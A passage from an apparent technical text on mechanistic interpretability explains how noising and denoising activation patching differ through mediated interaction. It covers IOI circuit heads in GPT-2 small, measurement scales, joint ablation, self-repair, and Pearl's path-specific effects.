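Vaidvanathan and colleagues derive a formula that shows what makes INT large or small. Let z* be the residual stream on the reference prompt, at the point where the mediator writes to it. Let δM be the change in the mediator's output from x* to x, and δB the change in everything else in the stream at that point. A function Ψ, which stands for all the later layers and the choice of outcome, turns the stream into Y. The four runs then evaluate Ψ at four points:

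- Y(x*) = Ψ(z*)
- Y(x*, M(x)) = Ψ(z* + δM)
- Y(x, M(x*)) = Ψ(z* + δB)
- Y(x) = Ψ(z* + δM + δB)

These points are the corners of a parallelogram. The pure indirect effect is the change in Ψ along one side, and the total indirect effect is the change along the opposite side. They can differ only if the slope of Ψ in the direction δM changes as we cross from one side to the other. A change of slope is a second derivative, so we can write INT as an integral. Let s measure how far the mediator has moved and t how far the bypass has moved, each from 0 to 1, and let g(s, t) = Ψ(z* + s·δM + t·δB). Then

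INT = [g(1, 1) − g(0, 1)] − [g(1, 0) − g(0, 0)] = ∫₀¹ ∫₀¹ ∂²g/∂s∂t ds dt

By the chain rule, this is

INT = δMᵀ H̄ δB

where H̄ is the Hessian of Ψ, its table of second derivatives, averaged over the parallelogram. In the worked example, we can store B and M as the two coordinates of z. The second derivative of B + M + B·M is 1 when taken once in each coordinate, and 0 when taken twice in the same one. With δM = (0, 2) and δB = (1, 0), the formula gives 2 × 1 × 1 = 2, which is correct.

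INT is therefore at most the length of δM times the length of δB times the greatest curvature of Ψ in the parallelogram. If the later layers are affine there (linear plus a constant), the curvature and the interaction are both zero, however far the activations move. The interaction can also be zero when the function is curved, as in the earlier example Y = B² + M², where the effects of B and M add.

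Similar prompts produce little interaction because the interaction depends on the product of two changes. Suppose we halve both changes in the worked example, so that B rises from 0 to 0.5 and M from 1 to 2. The pure direct and indirect effects each fall by half, from 2 to 1, but the interaction falls by three-quarters, from 2 to 0.5.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues tested the relationship on six IOI heads in GPT-2 small by moving each head's patched activation gradually from its clean to its corrupted value, and found that the size of INT grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved. Their figures for heads in the last layer also fit the formula, since only one MLP and a final rescaling come between those heads and the logits. The three last-layer heads in the IOI circuit have average interactions of 0.002, 0.015 and 0.021, although one of them, head 11.10, has a pure indirect effect of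 −0.849.

### When noising and denoising rank heads alike

Researchers often use patching to rank components, so Vaidvanathan and colleagues compared the rankings by pure and total indirect effect. Their measure was Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. These are the results for all 144 heads of GPT-2 small:

| Task and corrupted prompt | Rank correlation |
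|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement, one word changed between singular and plural | 0.996 |
| IOI, names swapped | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | 0.603 |
| Greater-Than, first year changed to end in 01 | 0.513 |
| IOI, three new names (pABC) | 0.509 |

Greater-Than prompts have the form "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", and the model should prefer endings above 32. On IOI and Greater-Than, the correlation is even lower in larger models. It is 0.15 for GPT-2 medium on IOI and 0.10 for GPT-2 XL on Greater-Than.

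The tasks fall in the order we would expect from the formula, but a rank correlation can exaggerate the disagreement between rankings. Most heads have almost no effect, so many of them could change places without affecting the account of the circuit. On the IOI task, head 5.5 ranks 19th by pure indirect effect, at +0.020, and head 0.10 ranks 129th, at −0.012, so more than a hundred places cover a range of only about 0.03 in logit difference. The disagreement among the strongest heads is more serious, and the correlation alone does not reveal it.

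Choosing prompts that keep INT small would make the two measures agree, but both can then miss relevant heads. With swapped names, the measures agree partly because neither finds the four induction heads. None of these heads ranks in the top 26 by total indirect effect, although head 5.5 ranks second with pABC prompts. Induction heads help signal that a name occurs twice. The corrupted prompt still contains a repeated name after a swap, so the swap probably changes this signal too little for patching to detect.

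Interaction is also rare in the compiled Tracr models that researchers use to test circuit-finding methods. Vaidvanathan and colleagues examined 129 such models. In 99 of them, the absolute value of INT was below 0.00001 for every mediator and every pair of inputs. Even in the other 30, INT was zero in nearly half of the cases where patching changed the output.

Models compiled with Tracr store each variable of a program in its own part of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. Interaction can arise in these models only when an operation combines the mediator's output with another variable that the change of input affects, for instance by comparing two counts. Such combinations are common in trained language models, so a method that performs well on compiled models may fail there.

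### Heads that interact with the IOI circuit

The IOI circuit allows a comparison between interactions and roles that Wang and colleagues had already worked out. Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured every head on 1,000 pairs of prompts, with a pABC prompt as the reference. These are some of the averages, in units of logit difference:

| Head | Group | PIE (denoising) | INT | TIE (noising) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
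| 9.9 | Name mover | +2.575 | −2.281 | +0.294 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | +1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 |
| 10.0 | Name mover | +0.821 | −0.443 | +0.378 |
| 10.10 | Backup name mover | +0.481 | −0.368 | +0.113 |
| 9.7 | Backup name mover | +0.154 | +0.181 | +0.336 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | +1.236 | +1.214 |
| 5.5 | Induction | +0.020 | +1.062 | +1.082 |
| 3.0 | Duplicate token | 0.000 | +0.544 | +0.544 |
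| 4.11 | Previous token | +0.001 | +0.451 | +0.451 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | +0.365 | −1.249 |

Inserting the clean output of head 9.9 into a corrupted run raises the logit difference by almost 2.6, but removing that output from a clean run lowers it by only 0.3. In Pearl's 2014 terms, a large part of the behaviour can be *explained* by mediation through this head, but very little of it is *owed* to that mediation.

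Two simple cases help with reading the signs. Kaufman, MacLehose and Kaufman (2004), in *A further critique of the analytic strategy of adjusting for covariates*, list 18 ways a person can respond to an exposure and an intermediate if all three variables are yes-or-no and neither cause ever prevents the outcome. The exposure and the intermediate interact in six of them. In only two of these six does the exposure also change the intermediate, as mediated interaction requires:

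| The outcome occurs if | PDE | PIE | TIE | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both the mediator and the bypass change (AND) | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| either the mediator or the bypass changes (OR) | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The drug that works only when the patient also takes aspirin is an AND case. Heimersheim and Nanda used AND and OR cases to explain why noising and denoising find different components. Denoising misses a component that helps only in combination with others (AND), while noising misses one that other components can replace (OR).

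All three name movers and five of the eight backup heads have a positive pure effect and a negative interaction. This suggests that the rest of the network can do without the head, either because other heads do similar work or because something downstream offsets the change. Researchers have to patch several heads together to find out which components are responsible, because the figure for one head cannot identify them.

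**Positive interaction with a pure effect near zero.** The duplicate token, previous token and induction heads contribute almost entirely through interaction, and the S-inhibition heads contribute mostly through it. Vaidvanathan and colleagues explain that a pABC prompt has no repeated name for these heads to process. The outcome also matters because it compares "Mary" with "John", and neither name appears in the corrupted prompt. A head that only redirects the name movers' attention can make them copy "Alice" instead of "Tom", but this does little to favour Mary over John.

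Zhang and Nanda's results support this explanation. When they swapped the second "John" for "Mary", both names were still available to copy, and restoring the S-inhibition heads' clean outputs recovered all of the lost logit difference. So these heads can have a large pure indirect effect, and its absence with pABC prompts depends on the choice of reference.

Both negative name movers have a negative pure effect and a positive interaction. Vaidvanathan and colleagues interpret this as the rest of the network partly counteracting the heads' harm. The evidence comes mainly from head 10.7, because the interaction of head 11.10 is only +0.021.

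Positive interaction thus amplifies a helpful head and weakens a harmful one, so its sign is hard to interpret without the sign of the pure effect. The signs also do not match the groups exactly. Head 9.7 belongs to the backup group but has positive interaction, although Wang and colleagues had already noted that it behaves differently from a name mover.

Each measure ranks some important heads too low. The top 26 heads by pure indirect effect include only one of the nine duplicate token, previous token and induction heads. The top 26 by total indirect effect include all nine, but head 9.9 falls from first to twelfth place and head 9.6 from second to 142nd. Head 9.6 falls so far because removing it from a clean run slightly improves the model's performance. It would fall less if we ranked heads by absolute size, since its effect of −0.473 is the ninth largest in the circuit by that standard.

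Vaidvanathan and colleagues recommend reporting the interaction as well as the pure effect. They follow Ikram and VanderWeele, who object to the habit of treating mediated interaction as a statistical nuisance. Researchers who have run both noising and denoising already have all four outcomes, so reporting the interaction takes little extra work.

### Is denoising the purer measure?

Vaidvanathan and colleagues describe the pure indirect effect as the part of the effect that flows only through the component, and the total indirect effect as that part plus the interaction. They prove that denoising gives the effect along the component's own path when the bypass stays at its corrupted value. Noising also gives the effect along that path, but with the bypass held at its clean value, and neither measure is more fundamental than the other.

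Reversing the change, as in Pearl's Theorem 3, turns the total indirect effect into a pure one with the opposite sign, and leaves INT the same:

TIE(x* → x) = −PIE(x → x*)

Here are two of the heads above with each prompt as the reference:

| Head | Reference prompt | PIE | INT | TIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Corrupted | +2.575 | −2.281 | +0.294 |
| 9.9 | Clean | −0.294 | −2.281 | −2.575 |
| 5.5 | Corrupted | +0.020 | +1.062 | +1.082 |
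| 5.5 | Clean | −1.082 | +1.062 | −0.020 |

Denoising appears to be free of interaction when the corrupted prompt is the reference, and noising appears to be when the clean prompt is the reference. Both results come from the same four forward passes.

The interpretation of the signs also changes. With the clean prompt as the reference, the interaction of head 9.9 has the same sign as its pure effect, so the rest of the network seems to amplify the head instead of making it dispensable. Head 5.5 changes in the opposite way. This happens because reversing a change swaps AND and OR. If an outcome needs two causes, removing either one prevents it. A statement such as "this head is redundant" must therefore specify the direction of the change. Head 9.9 is largely redundant for keeping the right answer in a clean run, but not for producing it in a corrupted one.

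There may be good reasons to prefer one prompt as the reference. A pABC prompt, for example, lacks the information the task requires, so it is a natural starting point for asking what a component adds. But in a corrupted run, the rest of the network is still processing a sentence about Alice, Tom and Susan, and the pure indirect effect depends on how later layers combine the patched output with that sentence. When neither prompt is a more natural reference, as with a singular and a plural subject, the choice is arbitrary.

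Averaging the two measures avoids having to choose between them, and assigns half of the interaction to the component and half to its bypass. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value. In the worked example, it gives 3 to each, and the two shares add up to the total effect of 6. Swapping the prompts changes only the sign. However, the average is ½ in both the AND case and the OR case, so it doesn't distinguish them as the interaction does.

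### Interaction on different output scales

The curvature formula includes the outcome in Ψ, so the scale on which researchers measure the outcome can create or remove interaction. Suppose a component adds 1 to the logit difference and its bypass adds 3, starting from zero, and the two contributions simply add. The probability ratio of the two words is the exponential of their logit difference, which lets us express the same four runs on three scales:

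| Outcome | Neither changed | Component only | Bypass only | Both | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Probability ratio | 1 | 2.7 | 20.1 | 54.6 | +32.8 |
| Right word's share of the two probabilities | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.98 | −0.20 |

The same computation can have zero, positive or negative interaction, depending on the scale used to measure the output. The effects add in logits, so the interaction is zero. They multiply in a probability ratio, which makes the interaction positive. The interaction is negative for a share because a share cannot exceed 1, so the component can add little once the bypass has raised it to 0.95.

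Kaufman and colleagues conclude that a total effect splits reliably into direct and indirect parts only if researchers measure effects as differences and nobody responds in any of the six interacting ways. They particularly warn epidemiologists about ratios. For a network, researchers must also choose whether to take differences of logits, probabilities or ratios. An advantage of logits is that the network computes them from its final stream by a linear map, apart from the rescaling, so interaction measured in logits comes from the layers themselves and not from the formula that converts logits into probabilities. A researcher who wants to know how often a model will produce a certain word may still prefer probabilities, but should expect some interaction from that formula.

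A change of scale cannot remove every interaction. If a component raises the output with one bypass value and lowers it with another, any rescaling that preserves the order of outputs will preserve this reversal. Vaidvanathan and colleagues mention a study with a similar reversal, in which drinking alcohol was associated with more *Helicobacter pylori* infection in younger adults and less in older ones. On average, head 9.6's clean output raises the logit difference in a corrupted run and lowers it in a clean one, so its interaction is probably not just a result of the chosen scale.

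### Adding up effects that multiply

The choice of scale matters more when researchers add up the effects of many components, because independent effects multiply on a ratio scale. If 100 components each multiply a probability ratio by 1.05, their proportional effects sum to 5, but changing all of them together has a proportional effect of about 130. On the log scale, the sum and the joint effect are both 4.88, so the apparent synergy comes entirely from the scale.

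Vig and colleagues inferred synergy between neurons from a gap of this kind. We can check how much of it multiplication alone could produce. A proportional effect e multiplies the ratio by 1 + e, which is never more than the exponential of e. If the separate effects on a prompt sum to S and the neurons multiply independently, their joint effect on that prompt is therefore at most exp(S) − 1. Applying this limit to the published averages gives:

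| Model | Sum of separate effects | Limit if neurons multiply independently | Measured joint effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT-2 | 6.8 | about 900 | 130.9 |
| GPT-2 small | 4.0 | 54 | 112.3 |
| GPT-2 medium | 3.5 | 32 | 116.0 |
| GPT-2 large | 2.1 | 7 | 96.9 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.9 | 17 | 225.2 |

The published averages cannot show whether the neurons reinforce one another or only multiply a ratio. Multiplication could account for the whole gap in the smallest model. In the other four, the joint effect exceeds the limit. This would suggest synergy on a single prompt, where the limit applies, but these figures are averages over thousands of prompts. Suppose the separate effects sum to 2.5 on half of the prompts and to 5.5 on the other half. The average sum is then 4, as in GPT-2 small, but the average of the two limits is about 127, which is more than the measured 112.3. To find out whether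 the neurons reinforce one another, one would have to take logarithms on each prompt and compare the sum of the separate effects with the joint effect before averaging.

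## Effects of several components patched together

The effect of patching several components at once can differ from the sum of their separate effects, even on a scale where independent contributions add. Most studies score components one at a time, use the scores to choose a set such as a circuit, and then ablate or keep the whole set. The scores are a reliable guide to the set's combined effect only if its components do not interact.

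### When either head is enough

The AND and OR cases can also arise between two heads, A and B. In an OR structure either head is enough, and in an AND structure the model needs both. The outcome is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it does not:

| Heads with their clean output | OR | AND |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 1 |
| A only | 1 | 0 |
| B only | 1 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

In the OR structure, noising one head changes nothing because the other still supplies the answer. Each head therefore has a total indirect effect of zero, but noising both removes the behaviour completely. Denoising either head in a corrupted run fully restores the behaviour. In the AND structure, noising either head removes the behaviour, and denoising only one restores none of it.

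Heimersheim and Nanda treat noising as a test of whether a component is necessary to maintain a behaviour, and denoising as a test of whether it is sufficient to restore it. They expect AND structures where a later component depends on an earlier one, and OR structures where heads back each other up.

An invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" illustrates how components depend on each other. A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron responds to the two words together by raising the score of "Prize". If the corrupted prompt consists of random words, noising finds the head, the neuron and both embeddings. Denoising finds only the neuron, because its clean activation already includes the earlier components' contributions.

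### Expanding a joint effect

Let L(S) be the fall in the outcome when a researcher noises every component in the set S. For a single component, this is its total indirect effect. For two components, the cross-interaction is the part of the joint effect that the separate effects leave over:

xINT(A, B) = L(A, B) − L(A) − L(B)

xINT equals the change in A's effect when B is ablated, which is the same as the change in B's effect when A is ablated. It is 1 − 0 − 0 = +1 in the OR structure and 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 in the AND structure. INT has the opposite signs in these two cases. A positive xINT means that a component matters more when the other is missing, whereas a positive INT means that it matters more when the rest of the network has also changed to x.

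With three components, the three-way term is what remains after subtracting the single effects and the pair terms:

xINT(A, B, C) = L(A, B, C) − [L(A) + L(B) + L(C)] − [xINT(A, B) + xINT(A, C) + xINT(B, C)]

Continuing in this way gives the general expansion that Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove:

L(S) = Σ TIE(M) over the components M in S + Σ xINT(T) over the subsets T of S with two or more members

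The expansion is always exact, because each term is defined as the part of the joint effect that the terms for smaller sets leave over. It helps predict a joint effect only if the terms for larger groups are small, which the theorem does not guarantee. A set of n components has 2ⁿ − 1 terms, including n for single components and n(n − 1)/2 for pairs. The 26 heads of the IOI circuit have about 67 million terms, 325 of them for pairs. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small have 10,296 terms for pairs.

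Testing every pair may still miss an effect. If any one of three heads can produce the answer alone, all the single effects and pair terms are zero, and the three-way term accounts for the whole effect. The three-way term is also +1 when the model needs all three heads, so its sign does not distinguish redundancy from dependence, unlike the sign of a pair term in these simple cases.

### Joint patching of the IOI circuit

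Vaidvanathan and colleagues also measured joint effects on their 1,000 pairs of IOI prompts, by noising whole sets of heads at once:

| Heads ablated | Fall in logit difference |
|---|---|
| The 26 circuit heads | 4.75 |
| The other 118 heads | 1.44 |
| All 144 heads | 3.68 |

Ablating the other heads lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact but raises it by 1.08 when the circuit is already ablated, so the cross-interaction between the circuit and the other heads is −2.52. Ablating every head therefore does less damage than ablating the circuit alone, as it did for 860 of the 1,000 pairs. With the circuit ablated, the other heads push the model towards the wrong name, whereas in a simple AND structure they would have no effect. A faithfulness test would not reveal that their effect reverses, because it ablates them only while the circuit is intact.

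Inside the circuit, the 26 published single-head effects add up to 5.66, so the cross terms must come to about −0.9. Their sum is small because larger terms partly cancel. The 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head with a duplicate token, induction or previous token head all have negative cross-interactions, which sum to −3.49. This is the AND pattern, since the S-inhibition heads depend on information about the repeated name from the earlier heads.

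All eight pairs of an S-inhibition head and a negative name mover have positive cross-interactions, which sum to +2.62. The two types of head do different work. Without S-inhibition head 8.6, the effect of negative name mover 10.7 shrinks from −1.25 to −0.62, so the harm from 10.7 depends on 8.6. A positive pair term may therefore indicate either redundancy or harm that depends on another component.

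The backup name movers would seem the likeliest place to find redundancy. Four of them behave like name movers and have negative INT, which would make sense if they duplicated the name movers' work. In that case, their effects should grow once the three name movers are gone:

| Backup head | Behaves like a name mover | TIE in the intact model | TIE with the name movers ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
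| 9.0 | Yes | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| 10.1 | Yes | +0.11 | +0.13 |
| 10.10 | Yes | +0.11 | +0.10 |
| 10.6 | Yes | +0.18 | +0.27 |
| 10.2 | No | +0.05 | +0.31 |
| 11.9 | No | +0.05 | +0.11 |
| 9.7 | No | +0.34 | +0.36 |
| 11.2 | No | −0.36 | +0.24 |

Three of the four heads that resemble name movers barely change. Head 10.2 gains much more, and head 11.2 switches from harming task performance to improving it. Negative name mover 10.7 changes more than any of the backup heads, from −1.25 to +0.27. Much of the compensation thus seems to come from heads that stop opposing the right answer rather than from spare name movers taking over. *Copy Suppression* (2023) supports this reading, attributing 39 per cent of the compensation after the same knockout to the two negative name movers.

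Joint patching also showed that MLPs 1 and 2 in the Greater-Than circuit partly do the same job, although the circuit's early MLPs were originally described largely as a chain. In a chain, ablating one MLP deprives the next of input, so the cross-interaction should be negative. But ablating MLP 1 lowers the outcome by 0.374 and MLP 2 by 0.517, while ablating both lowers it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum. Scoring the two MLPs separately therefore understates their joint importance.

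### Missed causes and broken chains

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) traces such problems to the counterfactual theory of causation. In its simplest form, the theory says that C causes E if E would not have happened without C. Suppose Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle and hit it at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it. The bottle would still have broken without Suzy's rock, and likewise without Billy's, so by this test neither rock caused it to break. Philosophers call this overdetermination. If Suzy's rock instead arrives first and breaks the bottle before Billy's can, they call it preemption.

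Mueller classes backup heads as preemption and argues that ablating one component at a time will find the active component but miss its backup. This is true only if the backup doesn't fully compensate for the ablation. If it does, the output stays the same and the method misses both components. Similarly, the bottle would still have broken if Suzy had not thrown her rock, because Billy's would have broken it.

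In 2024, Mueller knew of no demonstrated case of simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. The contributions of components with similar roles usually add, so ablating one still has a measurable effect. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) found this additive pattern in models given an image that conflicts with their prior knowledge. In Qwen-VL 7B, ablating individual heads that favour the prior answer reduces that answer's lead by 0.2 to 1.7 logits. The heads look redundant only because the study counts changed answers. Ablating all 21 changes many answers, but for 85.5 per cent of those examples no single head is enough to do so. The apparent redundancy is lower in PaliGemma 3B, where the figure is 35.3 per cent and one head accounts for 60.3 per cent of the group's effect.

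*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) describes a closer match within a single attention head. Suppose the head gives two tokens a weight of 0.5 each and would copy the same information from either. If a researcher blocks one token, the other token's weight rises to 1 because the weights must add up to 1. The head's output therefore stays the same when either token is blocked alone, even though both were contributing.

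Mueller's second argument is that dependence is not transitive, so A can affect B and B can affect the output without A affecting the output. Suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The boulder caused the hiker to duck, and ducking caused the hiker to survive, but the boulder did not cause the survival, since the hiker would have survived without the boulder too.

If A affects B and B affects the output, then A also affects the output, provided that B lies on every path from A to the output and A can bring about every value that B can take. A single head or neuron is unlikely to meet these conditions because other paths bypass it, whereas the whole residual stream lies on every path. The arrows in a circuit diagram therefore show only local effects, and researchers have to test separately whether a component at the start of a chain affects the output.

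The opposite mistake is to discard every component that has no measurable effect on the output, because some of them may explain how an important intermediate result arises. Mueller re-examined a Pythia 70M circuit for continuing numbered lists, which included a layer 3 feature for "the next item in a sequence" with no features leading into it. When Mueller measured effects on that feature's activation instead of on the logits, the inputs appeared: features for particular numbers fed into features for lists of numbers, which fed into features for increasing sequences. The search also found a feature for citation markers, which may only reflect the texts used. However, keeping every local dependence would soon make a circuit unreadable.

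### Self-repair

When researchers ablate a component, later components often make up for part of the loss. Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout during training caused the backup heads they found. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar behaviour in a seven-billion-parameter model of the Chinchilla family, which was trained without dropout.

They gave the model 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and compared two measures for each layer. The first was the layer's direct contribution, through the residual stream, to the logit of the model's top answer. The second was the fall in that logit when they replaced the layer's output with its values from other prompts. They expected this ablation to lower the logit by at least the direct contribution, because it also deprives later layers of input. For most prompts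 and layers, it lowered the logit by less. When they ablated middle layers, changes in later layers restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. The relationship was strongest at layer 23 of 32, where compensation explained 92 per cent of the variance.

McGrath and colleagues found two sources of compensation. In some cases, a later attention layer acted as a backup, contributing more after an earlier one was removed. They also found that late MLPs tend to lower the top answer's score, which they call erasure, and do so less when the attention layer promoting that answer is removed. The two can look similar when P is removed. Suppose component P directly contributes 1 to the logit, and a second component either adds 0.7 when P is missing (backup) or subtracts 0.7 when P is present (erasure). Removing P lowers the logit by 0.3 in both cases.

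| | Intact | Without P | Without the second component | Without both | xINT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup | 1 | 0.7 | 1 | 0 | +0.7 |
| Erasure | 0.3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | +0.7 |

Only a backup can perform P's function, but ablating P lowers the logit by just 0.3 whether the second component is a backup or performs erasure, and the cross-interaction is the same in both cases. To tell them apart, researchers need to ablate the second component alone. This has no effect on the logit if the component is a backup and raises the logit if it performs erasure.

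Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested individual heads on ordinary text, including a million tokens for Pythia-1B. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit when a head is ablated, minus the change in the head's direct contribution. If a head contributes 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They found self-repair in several model families, especially in later layers, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's contribution, so ablating the head improved the prediction.

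Part of self-repair comes from the model's final rescaling and involves no other head or neuron. Before computing the logits, the model divides the final stream by a number proportional to the stream's length. The output of a head that raises the right word's logit often points in the same direction as the rest of the stream. Removing that output shortens the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and what is left becomes larger. Suppose the right word has a logit of 20, of which the head contributes 0.5, and the rescaling enlarges the remainder by 2 per cent. The new logit is 19.5 × 1.02 = 19.89, a fall of 0.11 instead of 0.5.

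Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for around 30 per cent of a head's direct contribution on average. They consider this estimate rough because the percentages were so erratic that they had to cap them at 0 and 100. They recommend holding the rescaling factor fixed during ablation, or at least avoiding zero ablation, which can change the factor most.

A few neurons account for much of the remaining repair, often by erasing less. In tests on the tokens where Llama-7B's head 30.8 mattered most, one neuron in the final MLP made up for at least 10 per cent of the head's contribution in over 40 per cent of cases. The neurons responsible vary with the prompt, so researchers cannot list them once and ablate them along with the head.

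Erasure also occurs without any intervention. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that adjacent layers partly reverse each other's contributions in five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma but not GPT-2. The cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' contributions averages about −0.2, where −1 means exactly opposite directions. When Patrawala and colleagues doubled a layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed it, the next layer opposed that direction less, and in some cases began to write in the same direction as the missing contribution. They caution that such extreme changes put the model into states that do not occur in ordinary use. But if the next layer normally cancels part of a contribution, removing that part should have little effect, even without a backup.

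It is still unclear why self-repair occurs. McGrath and colleagues speculate that parts of a network sometimes fail during training, which would reward robustness. Rushing and Nanda suggest that many layers may each reduce the error remaining in the prediction, so a later head performs a task if an earlier one has not. They note that previous token and induction heads do not seem to be repaired in this way, so this could be only part of the explanation.

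Single ablations are still somewhat useful because self-repair is incomplete. A few components matter far more than the rest, so one of them may stand out even after losing 70 per cent of its apparent effect. Components near the cut-off for inclusion in a circuit are more likely to be wrongly left out, especially if self-repair affects some of them more than others.

### Searching for groups

The most thorough remedy is to patch every combination of components. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) tested all 1,024 combinations of ten IOI heads in about 21 minutes on one processor. Heads with the same role were mostly redundant, while an early pair worked mainly in combination. The study reports that heads 9.9, 10.0 and 4.11 matter in pairs but that activation patching does not detect them. That failure must depend on the patching score, since Vaidvanathan and colleagues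 rank head 9.9 first by pure indirect effect and head 4.11 seventh by total indirect effect.

Each additional head doubles the number of combinations, so testing the full 26-head circuit at the same speed would take more than two and a half years. Treating its seven groups as single components would reduce the number of combinations to 128, but researchers would already have to know the groups.

Mueller proposes running both noising and denoising tests and keeping any component that has an effect in either. This handles the simple AND and OR structures but not a mixture of them. Suppose the model needs either both heads A and B or both heads C and D. Noising any one head leaves the other pair working, and denoising any one head does not complete a pair, so both tests miss all four heads.

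Greedy selection, which adds one component at a time, needs far fewer runs than testing every combination. Vig and colleagues used it, and Mueller considers it a reasonable compromise, but it can stop too early. In an OR structure, where either of two heads is enough to restore the behavior, greedy denoising picks one head, and adding the other then gives no further benefit, so the resulting circuit is faithful but incomplete.

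Wang and colleagues devised a test for this problem. They removed the same heads from the circuit and the full model, then compared their performance. If the circuit lacks a backup, the full model should do much better. The differences were small when they removed random sets of heads or whole groups. But when they searched greedily for the worst case, they found sets with differences of up to 3.09, or 87 per cent of the model's original logit difference. Most of these sets mixed heads from several groups in ways they could not interpret.

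It is often more practical to start from a known component and look for others whose effects change when it is ablated. *Conditional Co-Ablation* used this approach to identify the backup name movers much more reliably than single ablations did. Gradient methods can also approximate some joint effects without running each combination. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* adjusts the gradients to account for redundancy within attention, and achieved the best results at the time on the circuit-finding part of the MIB benchmark.

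Shapley values extend the equal split between a component and its bypass to the joint effect of many components. *Mechanist* (2026) describes using them to score a model's input features, and advises researchers to report the compute required and the approximation error. To score network components, researchers add them to the ablated set one at a time, in every possible order, and average each component's extra effect over the orders. A component's score is therefore its single effect plus an equal share of every cross term it belongs to. The scores always add up to the joint effect, but an exact calculation means measuring the effect of every combination, so large sets require a random sample of orders.

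As with a single component, averaging can hide the interaction. In the IOI results, averaging assigns half of the −2.52 interaction to the circuit and half to the other 118 heads, which gives scores of 3.49 for the circuit and 0.18 for the other heads. The 0.18 is the average of an effect of 1.44 when the circuit is intact and −1.08 when it is not, so the low score does not mean that those heads hardly matter.

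## Path-specific effects and path patching

An attention head can affect the model's output by several routes, and patching the head's whole output changes all of them at once. An S-inhibition head in GPT-2 small, for example, can affect the logits through the name movers, other heads or the MLPs. To measure the effect of one route, researchers have to change the head's contribution along that route and leave the other routes alone. Pearl's 2001 paper already defines this kind of path-specific effect, and the pure direct and pure indirect effects are special cases of it.

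### Switching on one path

We draw an edge from each variable to every variable whose equation uses it, and mark the edges on the paths of interest. We then change the input from x* to x. In each equation, the variables on marked edges take their new values, and all others keep the values they had under x*. The path-specific effect is the resulting change in the outcome.

Pearl illustrates this with a treatment X and two mediators in sequence, Z and W. Here is a version with numbers, in which X changes from 0 to 1:

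- Z = X
- W = Z + X
- Y = Z + W + Z·W

Three paths lead from X to Y. We can switch on each of them alone:

| Path switched on | Z, as used for W | X, as used for W | W | Z, as used for Y | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X → Z → Y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| X → W → Y | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| X → Z → W → Y | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| All three | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

Each of the three paths has an effect of 1, but the total effect is 5. The remaining 2 comes from the product Z·W, which contributes only when X → Z → Y and at least one path through W are both active. Each of the two paths through W then adds 1.

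We cannot isolate the path X → Z → W → Y by holding a mediator constant, because both Z and W have to change along it. Pearl's method instead holds some of the inputs to each equation constant.

In a model with one mediator, marking only the edge from X to Y gives the pure direct effect, and marking the other edges gives the pure indirect effect. In a transformer, denoising a head therefore measures the path-specific effect through it, as Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove.

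### A variable that needs two values

In the row for X → Z → W → Y, Z is 1 in the equation for W and 0 in the equation for Y. Pearl noted that data cannot identify this effect even if all the background conditions are independent, and left readers to work out which path-specific effects can be identified.

Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005) answered the question four years later in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*. Their example is AZT, a harsh drug for AIDS patients that can cause pneumonia and headaches. Doctors treat the pneumonia with antibiotics, and patients take painkillers for the headaches. Suppose we want to know how AZT would affect survival if patients took only the antibiotics they would have taken without it. Pneumonia affects survival both directly and through antibiotics, so we must use its value with AZT for the direct path and its value without AZT for the path through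 antibiotics.

Avin and colleagues call such a variable a recanting witness. It lies on a switched-on path from the treatment, and both a switched-on path and a switched-off path lead from it to the outcome. In a model with no unmeasured common causes, experiments can identify a path-specific effect if and only if there is no recanting witness. The same question about painkillers can be answered because, in this model, headaches affect survival only through painkillers and so never have to take two values.

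We cannot always work out survival in the mixed state from trial data. Suppose half the patients in each arm of a trial, with and without AZT, get pneumonia. Doctors give antibiotics to exactly those patients, and only untreated pneumonia is fatal, so everybody survives in both arms. If the same people get pneumonia either way, everybody would also survive in the mixed state. But if AZT causes pneumonia in one half and prevents it in the other, the antibiotics go to the wrong half and 50 per cent of patients die, even though the trial data are the same. Randomising antibiotics as well would not help, because we would still need to know whether each patient would get pneumonia with AZT and whether they would get it without.

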